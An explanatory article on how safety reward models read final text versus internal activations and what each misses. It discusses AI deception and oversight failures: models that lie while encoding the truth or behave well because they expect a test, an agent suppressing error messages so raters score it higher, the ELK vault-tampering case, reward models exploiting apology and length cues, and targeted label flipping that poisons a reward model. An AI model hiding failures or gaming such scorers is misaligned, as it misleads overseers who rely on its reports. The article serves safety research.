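# Reward models trained on final text versus on internal features: what each can miss about safety

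## What does each kind of safety scorer read?

A safety scorer is a program that gives a language model's answer a number or label for how harmful, dishonest or otherwise unwanted it is. Developers use these scores to block answers, choose between them, and train the model further. Some scorers use only the finished text. Others use the numbers that a neural network computes while it processes the text, which developers hope carry information about harm, knowledge or intent that the wording does not show. How strongly a result supports that hope depends on which network computed the numbers.

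### From a prompt to an answer

A language model takes in text as *tokens*, which are words or pieces of words. It looks up a list of numbers for each token and passes the lists through a stack of *layers*. Each layer updates every token's list, using the lists of the tokens before it. A token's list after a given layer is called an *activation*, or hidden state. *hacktrace* (2026), a study of cheating in code generation, reads activations from Qwen3-8B, an open model with 36 layers and 4,096 numbers in each activation. A ten-token prompt therefore produces 360 activations, or about 1.5 million numbers, before the model generates any text.

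The final layer's activation at the last token then goes through the unembedding matrix, which turns it into a probability for every token in the vocabulary. The software draws one token at random according to those probabilities, say "Rinse", appends it to the text, and runs the model again to get the next one. The user sees only the drawn tokens. A drawn token gets its own activations only when the model processes it as input. In *hacktrace*, when an answer reached the 600-token limit, the model never processed the last token, so the readings cover 599 tokens.

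Layers in such models use a *causal mask*, which lets a token draw on earlier tokens but not later ones. If the network's weights (the learned numbers in its matrices) are fixed, the activation at a token therefore depends only on that token and the ones before it. *Reward Models Are Secretly Value Functions* (2026) uses this property to get a score at every token from one network, since the scores differ only in how much of the text the network has processed.

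### What developers do with a score

A filter blocks an answer if its score is above a cutoff. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes a filter that Anthropic built against misuse involving chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. A detector that needs little computation screens every exchange and passes the suspicious ones to a more accurate detector that needs more, so a false alarm at the first stage adds some computation but doesn't cause a refusal. The complete system flagged 0.05% of production traffic. *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) explains how developers chose the cutoffs for the previous generation. They tried many combinations and kept the one that caught the most attacks within set limits on false alarms. Under one limit, the refusal rate on multi-turn conversations from WildChat, a collection of chat logs, could rise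 by at most 0.5 percentage points.

Ranking answers by score needs no cutoff. In *best-of-N sampling*, the model writes N answers to one prompt and the software returns the one with the highest score. Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, gives an example in which four answers score 0.7, 0.3, 0.5 and 0.2, so the software returns the first. If developers then fine-tune the model on the highest-scoring answers, the procedure is called rejection sampling, for which Lambert reports 10 to 30 or more answers per prompt. Ranking always returns an answer, so if all the answers are harmful, the user gets a harmful one.

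In reinforcement learning, the score becomes a reward. The model being trained, called the *policy*, writes answers, the scorer rates them, and an update to the policy's weights makes high-scoring answers more likely. The loop then repeats with new answers. Unlike a filter, a reward changes the model it scores, so training can exploit any systematic error in the scorer. For this reason, Lambert calls the reward signal "at best a proxy objective".

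In *Features as Rewards*, Prasad, Watts and colleagues (2026) trained detectors for invented facts in answers from Gemma-3-12B-IT, an open model from Google. Two of the detectors find doubtful claims, and two others grade the model's attempts to retract or correct them. The grades served as the reward during training and were used afterwards to pick the best of 32 attempts.

### Tools for reading activations

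Researchers usually read activations with a *probe*, a small classifier, often linear, that they train on labelled examples. A linear probe multiplies each number in the activation by a learned weight, then adds up the results and a learned offset. With an activation of (2, −1, 0.5), weights of (1, 0.5, 2) and an offset of −1, the score is 2 − 0.5 + 1 − 1 = 1.5, which the logistic function converts to a probability of 0.82. Real activations have thousands of entries. An answer also has many tokens, so a detector needs a rule for pooling scores across them.

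A *difference of means* is the average activation on harmful examples minus the average on harmless ones, and a new activation's score is its dot product with that difference. If the harmful average is (3, 1) and the harmless average is (1, 1), the difference is (2, 0). A new activation of (2.5, 4) then scores 2 × 2.5 + 0 × 4 = 5, compared with 6 for the harmful average and 2 for the harmless one. The direction of this difference may differ from the one a probe finds on the same examples. Fel, Kowal and colleagues (2026) explain in *Shaping & Monitoring Models through their Internal Representations* that a probe picks the direction that best separates the examples, while a difference of means estimates how activations move when the concept changes, provided that nothing else changes with it.

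Both tools need somebody to name the property in advance. A *sparse autoencoder* instead breaks activations into a long list of candidate properties that people can inspect afterwards. It is a network that rewrites an activation $x$ as a longer list $z$, in which nearly every entry is zero, and then rebuilds the activation from that list:

$$z = \mathrm{TopK}(W_{enc}(x - b)), \qquad \hat{x} = W_{dec}\,z + b$$

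TopK keeps the K largest entries and sets the rest to zero, and training minimises the squared distance between $x$ and $\hat{x}$. For example, (0.9, −0.4, 1.1) might become (0, 0, 2.1, 0, 0, 0.6, 0, 0). *Interpretable Reward Model via Sparse Autoencoder* (Zhang, Shi and colleagues, 2026) uses 16 times as many entries as the activation has numbers and sets K to 3/64 of the activation's length. For an activation of 4,096 numbers, that means 65,536 entries with 192 active. GPT-4o then described the entries based on the texts that activate them, giving labels such as "Profanity" and "Bypass Restriction".

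### A reward model also reads activations

A *text scorer* receives only the prompt and the written output. Text scorers include reward models, guard models (language models fine-tuned to label text as safe or unsafe) and general-purpose models used as judges. An *internal scorer* computes its score from activations. The two kinds overlap, because a modern text scorer is itself a neural network that computes its verdict from its own activations.

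The standard reward model makes this plain. As Lambert describes it, the builder takes a language model, feeds it the prompt and the answer, picks out the final hidden state at the last token, and applies a linear layer that outputs one number. The recipe goes back at least to InstructGPT, the forerunner of ChatGPT: *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022) replaces the unembedding with a projection to a single value. *reward-lens* (2026), a software library for taking reward models apart, writes the score as

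$$r = w^{\top}\,\mathrm{LN}(h_{final}) + b$$

where $h_{final}$ is the last layer's activation, LN a rescaling step, $w$ a list of learned weights and $b$ an offset. Apart from the rescaling, this is the linear probe from above. The head sits at the last token because only there has the network taken in the whole answer; *Reward Models Are Secretly Value Functions* finds the scores of standard reward models largely incoherent at earlier tokens.

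The head does not have to be linear. *BaseReward* (2025), which studies reward models that handle both images and text, got its worst results with a single linear layer and its best with a small two-layer network. Guard models often have no separate head and write their verdict as a word. *LLM Safety From Within* (Jiao, Liu and colleagues, 2026) points out that this word also comes from the last layer. Even the text-only baseline in *hacktrace*, a fine-tuned CodeBERT, applies a linear head to an activation.

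Reward models and probes differ in how much of the network their training changes. Reward-model training usually adjusts the network together with the head, using pairs of better and worse answers, while training a probe leaves the network unchanged. Jiao and colleagues train 14 million parameters on top of a 4-billion-parameter network, whereas fine-tuning a guard model of the same size updates all 4 billion.

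### Which layers, and whose

"Text versus internals" thus runs together two choices that a designer can make separately.

Safety scorers can differ in which layers they read. The formula allows a reward head to be applied at any layer, and *reward-lens* applies the same weights $w$ to the activation after every earlier layer to follow how the reward builds up. The result is approximate because it leaves out the rescaling. Zhang and colleagues cut their network at the midpoint, discard the upper half and compute the reward from a sparse autoencoder at the cut. SIREN, the detector in *LLM Safety From Within*, takes its inputs from all layers. Zhang and colleagues' method and SIREN both count as internal methods, but they still receive the answer from outside as text, as an ordinary reward model does.

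The other choice is which network's activations to read. Fel and colleagues call the network that supplies the activations the *reader* and list three options: the policy itself, a frozen copy of the policy with its starting weights, or a separate model. Cunningham and colleagues take the first option for part of their filter. Their linear probe reuses activations that the protected model has already computed to write its answer, so running the probe adds almost no computation. Prasad and colleagues compute their training reward on the base model's activations, not the student's. Fel and colleagues do the same in an experiment on harmful answers, using a difference of means at layer 19 of a frozen copy. *Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics* (2026) mixes approaches, using the policy's deep-layer hidden states to improve an otherwise ordinary reward model.

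| Whose activations | Which layers | Example | What the scorer gets from the generating model |
|---|---|---|---|
| A separate model's | Last | The standard reward model that Lambert describes | Text |
| A separate model's | One middle layer | The reward model of Zhang and colleagues | Text |
| A separate model's | All | SIREN, by Jiao and colleagues | Text |
| A frozen copy's | Layer 19 | The harmlessness reward of Fel and colleagues | Text |
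| The generating model's own | One or several | The linear probe of Cunningham and colleagues | Its activations |
| The policy's own, joined to a reward model | Deep layers of the policy | *Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics* | Text and activations |

A paper's wording does not always show which row applies. In another experiment, Fel and colleagues train Qwen3.5-9B and score it with what they call a frozen copy of a reference model. That reference model is Qwen3.6-35B, a different and much larger network, so this case belongs with the separate readers.

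### Why a frozen copy sees only the text

It may seem odd to file a frozen copy alongside outside readers, since it starts out as the same network. Write $x$ for the prompt, $y_{\le t}$ for the answer up to token $t$, and $\phi$ for the reader's weights. In the notation of Fel and colleagues the reader's activation is

$$z_t = f_{\phi}(x, y_{\le t})$$

and a detector turns $z_t$ into a score. For a frozen copy, $\phi$ stays at the policy's starting weights $\theta_0$ throughout training. The only things left that can vary are the prompt and the answer. Now take two policies, one fresh and one after heavy training, which happen to write the same sentence in reply to the same prompt. The frozen copy gives both the same score, whatever either network computed on the way to that sentence. If the detector reads each policy's own activations, $\phi$ is that policy's current weights $\theta$, and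 one sentence could score 1.5 for the first policy and −0.3 for the second.

Before the first update, it makes no difference whether the detector reads the policy's activations or those of the frozen copy. The two models have the same weights ($\theta = \theta_0$), and because of the causal mask, the copy rereading the text reproduces the activations that the policy had while writing it, up to rounding error. This requires giving the copy every token that the policy had, including any hidden instructions or reasoning. Training then changes the policy's weights, so the copy shows what the old model would have computed on the new model's text. The choice of which model to read also determines whether training can act directly on the activations that the detector scores.

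A frozen copy's middle layers may well get more out of an answer than a conventional classifier does. But everything they get out was in the text, so a good result with a frozen copy or a separate reader is evidence about how to read text, not about whether the generating model's state held something the text left out. Fel and colleagues put the same limit on monitoring with a different model, which "does not establish readability within the shaped model". Showing that the state held something more requires reading the generating model's own activations. It also requires running a good text scorer on the same answers and showing that it fails, because the text might have revealed the property too.

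### Grading a detector

Comparisons of this kind mostly use two measures. The *AUROC* is the chance that a detector scores a random harmful example above a random harmless one, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. If two harmful answers score 0.9 and 0.4 and two harmless ones score 0.6 and 0.1, the harmful answer scores higher in three of the four possible pairs, so the AUROC is 0.75. The *false-positive rate* is the share of harmless examples that the detector flags. With a cutoff of 0.5, the same detector flags one of the two harmless answers, a rate of 50%. Raising the cutoff to 0.7 brings the rate to zero, though the detector still misses the harmful answer at 0.4. The AUROC stays at 0.75 because it depends only on the order of the scores.

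A detector can therefore keep a high AUROC and still fail in use. *Honesty Is a Race* (2026) trains a probe on a base model's activations to distinguish problems with a derivable answer from problems without one, then applies it unchanged to trained versions of the model. The paper calls this a frozen probe. Only the probe is frozen, and the activations come from the trained model rather than from a frozen copy. Scores above zero mean "derivable". In ten training runs that the paper classes as collapsed, the average score was between +22 and +27 on derivable problems and between +2 and +13 on underivable ones. The AUROC was still 0.92 to 0.99, but the original cutoff of zero classified the average underivable problem as derivable. A new cutoff between the two groups would fix most of the errors, but finding it requires running labelled examples through the trained model.

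## Which safety properties show in the text, and which only in the model's state?

More training data can improve a poorly trained scorer, but it can't help one whose input lacks the information it needs. Whether text alone contains that information depends on the safety property being scored. A chemist could tell from the prompt and the answer whether the answer contains working instructions for a weapon, without knowing which model wrote it, because this is a property of the text. Whether the model believed its answer, what it was aiming at and which consideration determined its decision are properties of the model, and two models can write the same sentence while differing on all of them.

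### Truth and honesty

Truth and honesty illustrate the difference. *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (Friedl, Ward and colleagues, 2026) calls an answer truthful if the value it reports is the actual one. It calls an answer honest if no other value is more probable under the speaker's own model of the world, given what the speaker has observed. Suppose a weather model assigns a probability of 70% to rain and 30% to sunshine, and the day was sunny. "It rained" is then honest but false, while "It was sunny" is true but dishonest. Anyone with the weather records can grade both answers for truth, but grading them for honesty requires the model's probabilities, which appear in neither answer.

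Friedl and colleagues prove that in suitable environments, an agent with enough capability and information is honest exactly when it is truthful, because its best guess is always right. Rewarding truth would then also reward honesty on any question where the developer can check the facts. Their definition of honesty assumes that the model has beliefs, and they acknowledge that a real system may have no beliefs that anyone can interpret.

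### One hundred identical answers

Suppose developers have 100 fine-tuned versions of one model, and all of them give the same false answer to a question, word for word. In 50 versions, fine-tuning replaced the correct fact with the false one, so the answer is an honest mistake. The other 50 still encode the correct fact but have learned to state the false one, so the answer is a lie. A scorer that sees only the answers can't distinguish the lies from the mistakes, but one that reads the models' internal features might, because only the lying versions still encode the correct fact.

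Information theory measures this in bits. The entropy $H$ of something is the uncertainty about it, and an even split between two possibilities has an entropy of 1 bit. The mutual information between the belief $B$ and the text $T$ is the amount by which the text reduces that uncertainty:

$$I(B;T) = H(B) - H(B \mid T)$$

All 100 texts are the same, so reading one leaves the odds even. The remaining uncertainty is still 1 bit, so reading one provides 1 − 1 = 0 bits of information.

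Now suppose that a probe on each version's own activations is right 90% of the time in each group. It flags 45 of the 50 lies and 5 of the 50 mistakes. A flagged answer is a lie with probability 0.9 and an unflagged one with probability 0.1, so either way the remaining uncertainty is

$$-0.9\log_2 0.9 - 0.1\log_2 0.1 \approx 0.47 \text{ bits}$$

and the probe has given about 0.53 bits.

The general rule here is the *data-processing inequality*, which Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure*, summarise as information that "can only be lost by processing data". If the belief affects the text only through the activations $A$, then

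$$B \to A \to T \quad\Rightarrow\quad I(B;T) \le I(B;A)$$

The text cannot carry more information about the belief than the activations that produced it. This holds even when tokens are sampled randomly, because sampling only adds noise. But the inequality applies to all the activations behind the answer taken together. A probe that reads one layer at one token gets only part of them and may well pick up less than the text reveals. The text can also carry just as much information as the activations, so the inequality doesn't show that any real model's activations hold something extra.

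A text reward is a function $r(x, y)$ of the prompt and the answer, so all 100 versions receive the same reward. Developers can't raise the penalty for the lies without raising it for the mistakes. The same problem applies to good answers, since a model that behaves well because it expects a test gets the same reward as one that would behave well anyway. *Alignment via Training Against Probes Without Losing Monitorability* (2026) gives this as its main argument for training on activations, saying that output-based objectives "reward responses that look aligned".

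### The same text and the same weights

The example uses 100 versions because a single network with fixed weights can't give the same answer to the same prompt as a lie one time and a mistake another. Whether the answer is a lie or a mistake has to depend on the weights, as it does here, or on tokens that the scorer doesn't receive.

When the model is fixed and the text is complete, the activations contain no information that the text lacks. Pimentel and colleagues prove this for BERT, an early language model. Its activations are a function of the sentence, so they can't provide more information about a linguistic property than the sentence does. On the mild assumption that no two sentences produce the same activations, the activations provide exactly as much. The same reasoning applies to a generative model that processes its own answer.

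A probe can still be useful in that case, because mutual information ignores the work of getting information out. Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2020), in *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints*, give the example of intercepted messages in code. The messages have high mutual information with the enemy's plans, since unlimited computation would decrypt them, but a reader without the means to do so learns almost nothing. Their alternative measure first fixes the set $\mathcal{V}$ of predictors that the reader can use:

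$$I_{\mathcal{V}}(T \to B) = H_{\mathcal{V}}(B) - H_{\mathcal{V}}(B \mid T)$$

Here $H_{\mathcal{V}}$ is the lowest average prediction error (log loss) that any predictor in the set achieves, with or without the text. Computation can increase usable information, as decrypting a message does, but it cannot increase mutual information.

The generating model's weights and the question together determine whether the model will recall a particular date. A reader without the weights has to guess from how obscure the date looks.

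A frozen copy or a separate reader that rereads an answer therefore only reorganises the information in the text, but a simple probe may then find what would be hard to extract from the raw words. *A Bayesian Framework for Information-Theoretic Probing* (2021) describes BERT's activations as provably no more informative than the sentence but much more useful in practice.

If "harmful" means that an answer contains dangerous instructions, the text alone determines whether the answer is harmful, so a reward model that sees only the text loses no information about it. Two identical recipes for a toxin are equally dangerous whether or not the model recognised what it was writing. The resulting harm also depends on what the user does with the recipe, which the model's activations don't determine. A reward model trained on activations may still catch more harmful answers in practice, because harmful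 content may be easier to detect there, but a strong enough text-based one could in principle match it.

Comparisons between the two kinds of scorer thus depend heavily on how good the text reader is, because a text scorer's failure shows only that this scorer couldn't find the property. *Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models* (2026) predicts whether a model's eventual answer will be correct from the first 48 tokens it writes. On 412 answers that had not yet stated a conclusion, 45 of them wrong, a probe on hidden states reached an AUROC of 0.758. A classifier that used weighted word counts from the prompt and the same tokens reached 0.641. The interval for the difference runs from 0.03 to 0.21. Word counts are a weak way to read text, however, and the paper concludes that across questions, the hidden states do not beat every reader of the visible text.

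In *Masked by Consensus*, Ashuach, Gretz and colleagues (2026) ran a harder test, in which the outside reader was a model comparable to the one being judged. They trained probes to predict whether a model would answer a question correctly, using either its own activations or another model's. The activations came from processing the question alone, before any answer, so the inputs were the same and only the weights differed. On full test sets, a model's own activations had no reliable advantage. One reason is that the models succeeded or failed together on about 80% of factual questions and 75% of mathematical ones, so one model's activations can predict another's success well.

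On questions where one model was right and the other wrong, a model's own activations predicted its correctness better than the other model's activations did for factual recall, in all nine combinations of model and dataset. They did no better in mathematics. When Ashuach and colleagues added a 32-billion-parameter model to the comparison, the factual advantage was only 0.015 to 0.034 in AUROC on two of the three datasets, and less consistent on the third. Selecting these questions somewhat handicaps the probe that reads the other model's activations, because that model's own success is misleading there. But the same selection gave no advantage in mathematics, so it probably doesn't explain the whole result. Some of what a model has memorised seems to be detectable only from its own activations, whereas any competent reader can see how hard a maths problem is.

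### Eliciting latent knowledge

Even if a model's activations hold a belief that its output hides, training a scorer to find that belief requires labels. *Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021) illustrates the difficulty with a hypothetical AI system that guards a diamond in a vault by searching through possible sequences of actions. A network called the predictor forecasts what the vault's camera will show after each sequence, and people judge the forecast. Some sequences would let a thief take the diamond while the camera still shows it in place. To forecast that video correctly, the predictor presumably has to represent the tampering, although the video gives no sign of it.

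An obvious remedy is an internal scorer. Developers add a second output, the *reporter*, which uses the predictor's internal computations to answer questions such as "Is the diamond still there?" They train it on easy cases, in which people are sure of the answer. Two very different reporters would answer all of these cases correctly and so have the same training loss. A *direct translator* takes the diamond's location from the predictor's state and puts it into human terms. A *human simulator* computes what a person would conclude from the video. After a theft that people can't detect from the video, the direct translator answers "no" and the human simulator answers "yes". If the people who label the data make mistakes, training favours the human simulator because it reproduces their mistakes.

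The Alignment Research Center's *ELK prize results* describes a strategy that rewards reporters whose answers change with what is actually happening. It compares two imagined worlds with identical observations. In one, the diamond is safe, and in the other, it has been stolen and the camera hacked. The human simulator has to give the same answers in both worlds, just as a text reward has to give the 100 identical answers the same score.

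Friedl and colleagues prove a formal version of this worry. Suppose an evaluator grades every answer correctly during training but would make errors in some situation outside training. If the training method has no preference among agents that perform optimally in training, it may produce one that predicts the evaluator's verdict instead of an honest one. If the evaluator makes learnable mistakes during training, every agent that performs optimally in training is dishonest.

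The theorem shows that failure is possible with a perfect evaluator, but it doesn't estimate how likely failure is. It also doesn't rule out a training signal that depends on more than behaviour, and Friedl and colleagues suggest feedback from interpretability methods for future work. The vault story is a reason for caution about that approach. Its reporter has access to the predictor's internals but can still go wrong, because its labels come from what people can see.

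### What human raters don't see

Reward models have the same weakness, since their training data usually consists of people's choices between answers. Lang, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *When Your AIs Deceive You*, work out what happens when those people see only part of what the model did. In their main example, an agent installs software and the rater sees only a log, which the agent can keep clean by suppressing error messages. The rater has to average over everything that could have produced the log:

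$$G_{obs}(s) = \sum_{s'} q(s' \mid O(s))\, G(s')$$

Here $s$ is what happened, $O(s)$ is what the rater sees, $q$ is the rater's belief about what happened, and $G$ is the true value of each possibility.

Suppose a failed installation with a visible error is worth −5, a hidden failure −10, and no attempt 0. A rater who sees a clean log and thinks there is a 20% chance of a hidden failure and an 80% chance of no attempt scores it 0.2 × (−10) + 0.8 × 0 = −2. Hiding the error therefore raises the score from −5 to −2 while the true value drops from −5 to −10. If the rater thought a hidden failure was more than 50% likely, hiding the error would lower the score instead.

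Lang and colleagues prove a general version for cases where what happened fully determines what the rater sees. They compare a policy that is best by the raters' estimates but not in truth with one that is best in truth but not by the raters' estimates. Relative to the second policy, the first must show at least one of two faults. In *deceptive inflation*, raters overestimate the policy's results more, and its apparent value is higher. In *overjustification*, raters underestimate the policy's results less, but its real value is lower, for example because it prints a long log that the user doesn't want. Neither definition mentions belief or intent, so a policy can be deceptive in this sense without lying.

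Accounting for the rater's limited view helps only partly. In four small simulated cases, standard training never found the best policy. A corrected method found it in three, though Lang and colleagues attribute one of those successes to luck. Some ambiguity can remain even with unlimited comparisons and a perfect model of the rater. For example, a successful installation looks the same in the log whether or not the agent suppressed errors, so ratings reveal only the average value of the two cases. A complete log would supply the missing information here because it concerns the agent's actions, but even a complete log of actions might not show what a model believed.

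### Expression and reliance

Fel and colleagues also distinguish *expression*, the concepts that an output or activation contains, from *reliance*, the concepts that a decision depends on. Their example is a model that screens résumés. An outside judge can see that a résumé mentions the applicant's gender, but can't tell from the screener's "no" whether the decision depended on it.

An ordinary probe can show that a model represents a concept, but not that the model's decision relies on it. For example, a probe may find gender in the screener's activations even if the screener's decision ignores it. Similarly, a model has to recognise harm in order to refuse a harmful request, so a detector of harm in its activations may flag a good refusal. To measure reliance, Fel and colleagues split the network at a chosen layer, so that the lower part produces an activation and the upper part turns it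 into a score. They then measure how the score responds to changes in the activation along the concept's direction. In their training experiments, they penalise the square of that response.

They argue that only the model's own computation can answer a question about reliance. That seems right for a single decision, but experimenters can run the model on altered inputs and compare its answers. *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?* (2026) used this method to test the effect of race in 14 models, giving each one 24,024 paired job postings and requiring a "yes" or "no" answer. Hoffstedde, Hirota and colleagues (2026), in *Gender Bias in LLM Hiring Decisions*, found that five models favoured women in a Japanese hiring task. Removing the candidate's name eliminated nearly the whole effect, while an instruction to be gender-neutral made no meaningful difference. Neither study required access to activations.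 If a deterministic screener advances 60 of 100 candidates under one name and 50 of the same 100 under another, the name changed at least ten decisions, though no single "yes" shows this.

Such audits require the experimenter to change one part of the input and leave the rest alone. This is easy with a name, but harder with a model's belief or aim, which isn't a separate part of the prompt. Comparing a model's answers can still sometimes catch a lie. The MASK benchmark, which *Alignment via Training Against Probes Without Losing Monitorability* uses to test honesty, checks whether a model's answer under pressure contradicts the belief it states elsewhere. It would miss a model that gave the same false answer in both places.

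## How are safety scorers trained on text, and what do they miss?

A text scorer can in principle detect any harm visible in an answer. Whether it does depends on what it learned from its training examples, which usually carry little information. An example may record only which of two answers somebody preferred, or a one-word label for a whole conversation.

### Learning a reward from pairs

Training a preference reward model starts with a prompt and two answers. A person or another model picks the better answer, $a$, over the other, $b$. The reward model processes the prompt with each answer in turn, and its linear head outputs two numbers, $r_a$ and $r_b$. The Bradley–Terry model, a formula from 1952 for ranking things by paired comparisons, turns their difference into a probability that $a$ is the preferred answer:

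$$P(a \succ b) = \sigma(r_a - r_b) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r_a - r_b)}}$$

The loss is small when the model gives a high probability to the choice that the labeller made. Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues (2025), in *RewardBench 2*, write it in the usual form:

$$\mathcal{L} = -\log \sigma(r_a - r_b) = \log\left(1 + e^{\,r_b - r_a}\right)$$

Suppose a refusal is labelled as better than a harmful answer, but the untrained model scores the refusal 0.4 and the harmful answer 1.2. The difference is −0.8, so the model gives the labelled choice a probability of 0.31, and the loss is 1.17. Training then raises the refusal's score and lowers the harmful answer's, with a gradient of magnitude 1 − 0.31 = 0.69 on each. When the scores reach 1.5 and −0.5, the probability is 0.88, the loss is 0.13 and the gradient has shrunk to 0.12. Pairs that the model already orders correctly by a wide margin therefore have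 little effect on training.

The loss depends only on the difference between the two answers' scores. Adding 10 to both scores doesn't change it, so a score of 1.5 only ranks an answer against other answers to the same prompt and doesn't show that the answer is safe. If both answers in a pair are harmful, training still raises the score of the less harmful one.

The label also does not record the reason for the choice. If the preferred answers in the data tend to be longer or more apologetic, rewarding length or apology lowers the loss, just as detecting harm does. *Mitigating Reward Hacking in RLHF via Bayesian Non-negative Reward Modeling* (Duan, Rong and colleagues, 2026) lists length, phrasing and style among the cues that reward models overweight.

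### Guard models and judges

A guard model learns from single conversations instead of pairs. Developers fine-tune a language model to output "safe" or "unsafe" after reading a prompt and answer, often along with a list of forbidden categories. The loss is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gives the correct word. If an answer is harmful, a probability of 0.8 on "unsafe" gives a loss of 0.22, while 0.1 gives 2.30. Unlike a preference score, this probability is meaningful without a second answer to compare, so it can serve directly as a filter. It works less well as a reward, according to *Configurable Reward Model for Balanced Safety Alignment* (Jiang, Khodabande and colleagues, 2026), because such classifiers tend to output probabilities close to 0 or 1, which makes it hard to tell whether one bad answer is worse than another.

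A judge is a general-purpose language model that applies a written rubric. It needs no additional training examples, and developers can change the standard by editing the rubric. One refusal rubric in *Addressing Over-Refusal in LLMs with Competing Rewards* (2026) runs from 1 (a direct answer) to 5 (a reply that moralises, ends the conversation or refuses even safe neighbouring requests). The paper also uses OpenAI's GPT-5-mini to check whether replies to harmless prompts are refusals. Half of the reward on those prompts comes from this check, and the other half comes from a trained reward model that favours helpful answers.

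### Wrong labels

All of these scorers depend on somebody's view of what counts as harmful, and even competent labellers disagree. In *ForeSight* (2026), three judge models labelled the same answers from Llama-3.1-8B and disagreed on 21% to 32% of them, depending on the prompt set. The main experiments used only answers on which all three agreed, which gives cleaner labels but removes the borderline cases. Accuracy on the remaining answers therefore probably overstates how well a detector would do on all of them.

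Benchmarks contain wrong labels too. *Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory* (2026) flagged six items in the safety part of RewardBench 2. In one, the user asks for a *Game of Thrones* episode script. The benchmark counts a refusal on copyright grounds as correct and a short piece of fan fiction as wrong.

Scattered mistakes of this kind may matter less than a few that all point the same way. Shi, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *SAFER*, tested this by looking inside reward models with a sparse autoencoder. They built the reward models from Llama-3.2-1B and 3B with about 102,000 safety preference pairs, then trained an autoencoder with 16,384 entries on activations from three quarters of the way up the network. For each entry $i$, they added up its activity over the preferred answers, $h_i^+$, and over the rejected ones, $h_i^-$, and computed

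$$s_i = \frac{h_i^+ - h_i^-}{h_i^+ + h_i^- + C}$$

$C$ is the average of $h^+ + h^-$ over all entries, which keeps rarely active entries from getting extreme scores. If an entry has totals of 30 and 10, and $C$ is 20, its score is 20/60, or 0.33.

GPT-4o then rated the entries with the largest positive or negative scores for relevance to safety, and Shi and colleagues kept the 32 with the top rating. The highest-ranked entry, number 1472, has a score of 0.59, and GPT-4o described it as content that engages in or promotes harmful, explicit or discriminatory material. This is odd, because a positive score means the entry is more active in the *preferred* answers. Perhaps it responds to any discussion of harm, including refusals that explain what is wrong with a request. GPT-4o's ratings matched those of human annotators for over 80% of 500 random entries, but agreeing that an entry concerns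 safety doesn't establish what it responds to.

Shi and colleagues could still use the 32 features to find the pairs from which a reward model learns safety. They ranked all pairs by how strongly the preferred answer differed from the rejected one on these features, flipped the labels of the top pairs and retrained the model. They tested the results on RewardBench, where a reward model has to score the better of two answers higher. The first column of scores is for the model trained on unaltered data.

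| Llama-3.2-1B reward model | Unaltered | 0.5% flipped | 5% flipped |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety accuracy, pairs chosen by features | 92.3% | 83.1% | 71.8% |
| Chat accuracy, pairs chosen by features | 89.4% | 89.1% | 91.3% |
| Safety accuracy, pairs chosen at random | 92.3% | 93.2% | 92.8% |

Flipping the labels on about 500 well-chosen pairs, half a percent of the data, lowered safety accuracy by nine points and left chat accuracy almost unchanged. Flipping ten times as many at random did not reduce safety accuracy, but it lowered chat accuracy from 89.4% to 84.1%. A developer who checked only general chat quality would therefore have noticed the random errors and missed the targeted ones. The same problem could arise without sabotage, because a labelling guideline that is wrong about one topic would also produce errors in a consistent direction.

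Cleaning the data helped less. When Shi and colleagues removed the 4% of pairs that ranked lowest, safety accuracy rose to 94.2% in the smaller model and from 94.9% to 96.5% in the larger one. When they removed random pairs instead, the smaller model scored between 91.2% and 93.0%, so its gain from cleaning was not much larger than the variation between random subsets.

### Coarse labels

Even a correct label can be too coarse for a scorer to learn much from it. If one sentence in a ten-sentence response gives a dangerous dose, the label "unsafe" applies to all ten. A vague hint and a complete recipe also get the same label.

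The *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* (2025) describes a way to find where an answer becomes dangerous. The method cuts a labelled answer off after each token, generates several continuations and has a guard model check them. A harmless opening can also lead to unsafe continuations, so a judge model checks whether the text up to that token is already unsafe. The first token that both models flag as unsafe marks the boundary, and every later token gets the whole answer's label. The method doesn't locate the end of the dangerous part, so a harmless closing sentence is still labelled "unsafe". The report also adds a third label, "controversial", between safe and unsafe.

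*From Judgment to Interference* (2025) compared other ways to mark the harmful tokens. One method had a strong language model delete words until the answer became harmless, then counted the deleted words as harmful. A much cruder method did better in a preliminary test. It marked all the content words in a harmful answer and skipped words such as "the" and "of".

Coarse labels also hide the decisions behind them. For example, a "harmful" label doesn't record whether the judge thought the user wanted instructions or only an explanation. In *Auditing Safety Preference Supervision with Recorded Derivations*, Lyu and Rahmani (2026) had Llama-3.3-70B record such decisions as separate attributes, such as whether the prompt asks for actionable steps and whether the reply is a refusal. Eight written rules turn the attributes into a verdict, and a fixed ranking of verdicts determines which answer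 is preferred, so anyone can trace a label back to the attributes behind it.

The rules have a flaw. If a user asks how to do something on a sensitive topic, any reply with useful content counts as harmful compliance, even if it offers a safe alternative, because no attribute distinguishes safe alternatives from harmful help. Lyu and Rahmani point out that their records make a label reproducible but not necessarily correct, and they did not check the replies' attributes against human judgment.

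### Style in place of safety

Language models often open a refusal with an apology, so an apology is a good predictor of safety in most data. Chen and Goldfarb-Tarrant (2025), in *Safer or Luckier?*, measured how much judge models rely on apologies. They took answers to 576 safety prompts and made a copy of each that differed only by an added opening apology. Eleven judge models compared each answer with its copy, and the correct verdict was a tie because the content was the same.

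GPT-4 Turbo rated the apologetic copy safer more often than the original, by a margin of 97 percentage points. For GPT-4o the margin was 83 points. Cohere's Command R favored the original by 49 points, and the larger Command R Plus was almost neutral, so the bias isn't inevitable. It also shrinks when the answers differ in more than the apology. When judges compared answers from two different models, adding an apology to one model's answers moved its win rate by up to 15 points. These judges date from 2023 and 2024, and newer ones may be more resistant. A more lasting problem is that judges that agreed more with human labels were not reliably more resistant to such cues, so high agreement on ordinary data can hide a judge's reliance on them.

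Developers can write a rule against a shortcut once they know about it, but the rule covers only the cues they thought of. Under the judge prompt in *Safety Mid-Training* (2026), for example, a reply that opens with a disclaimer and then provides the harmful content counts as an answer, not a refusal.

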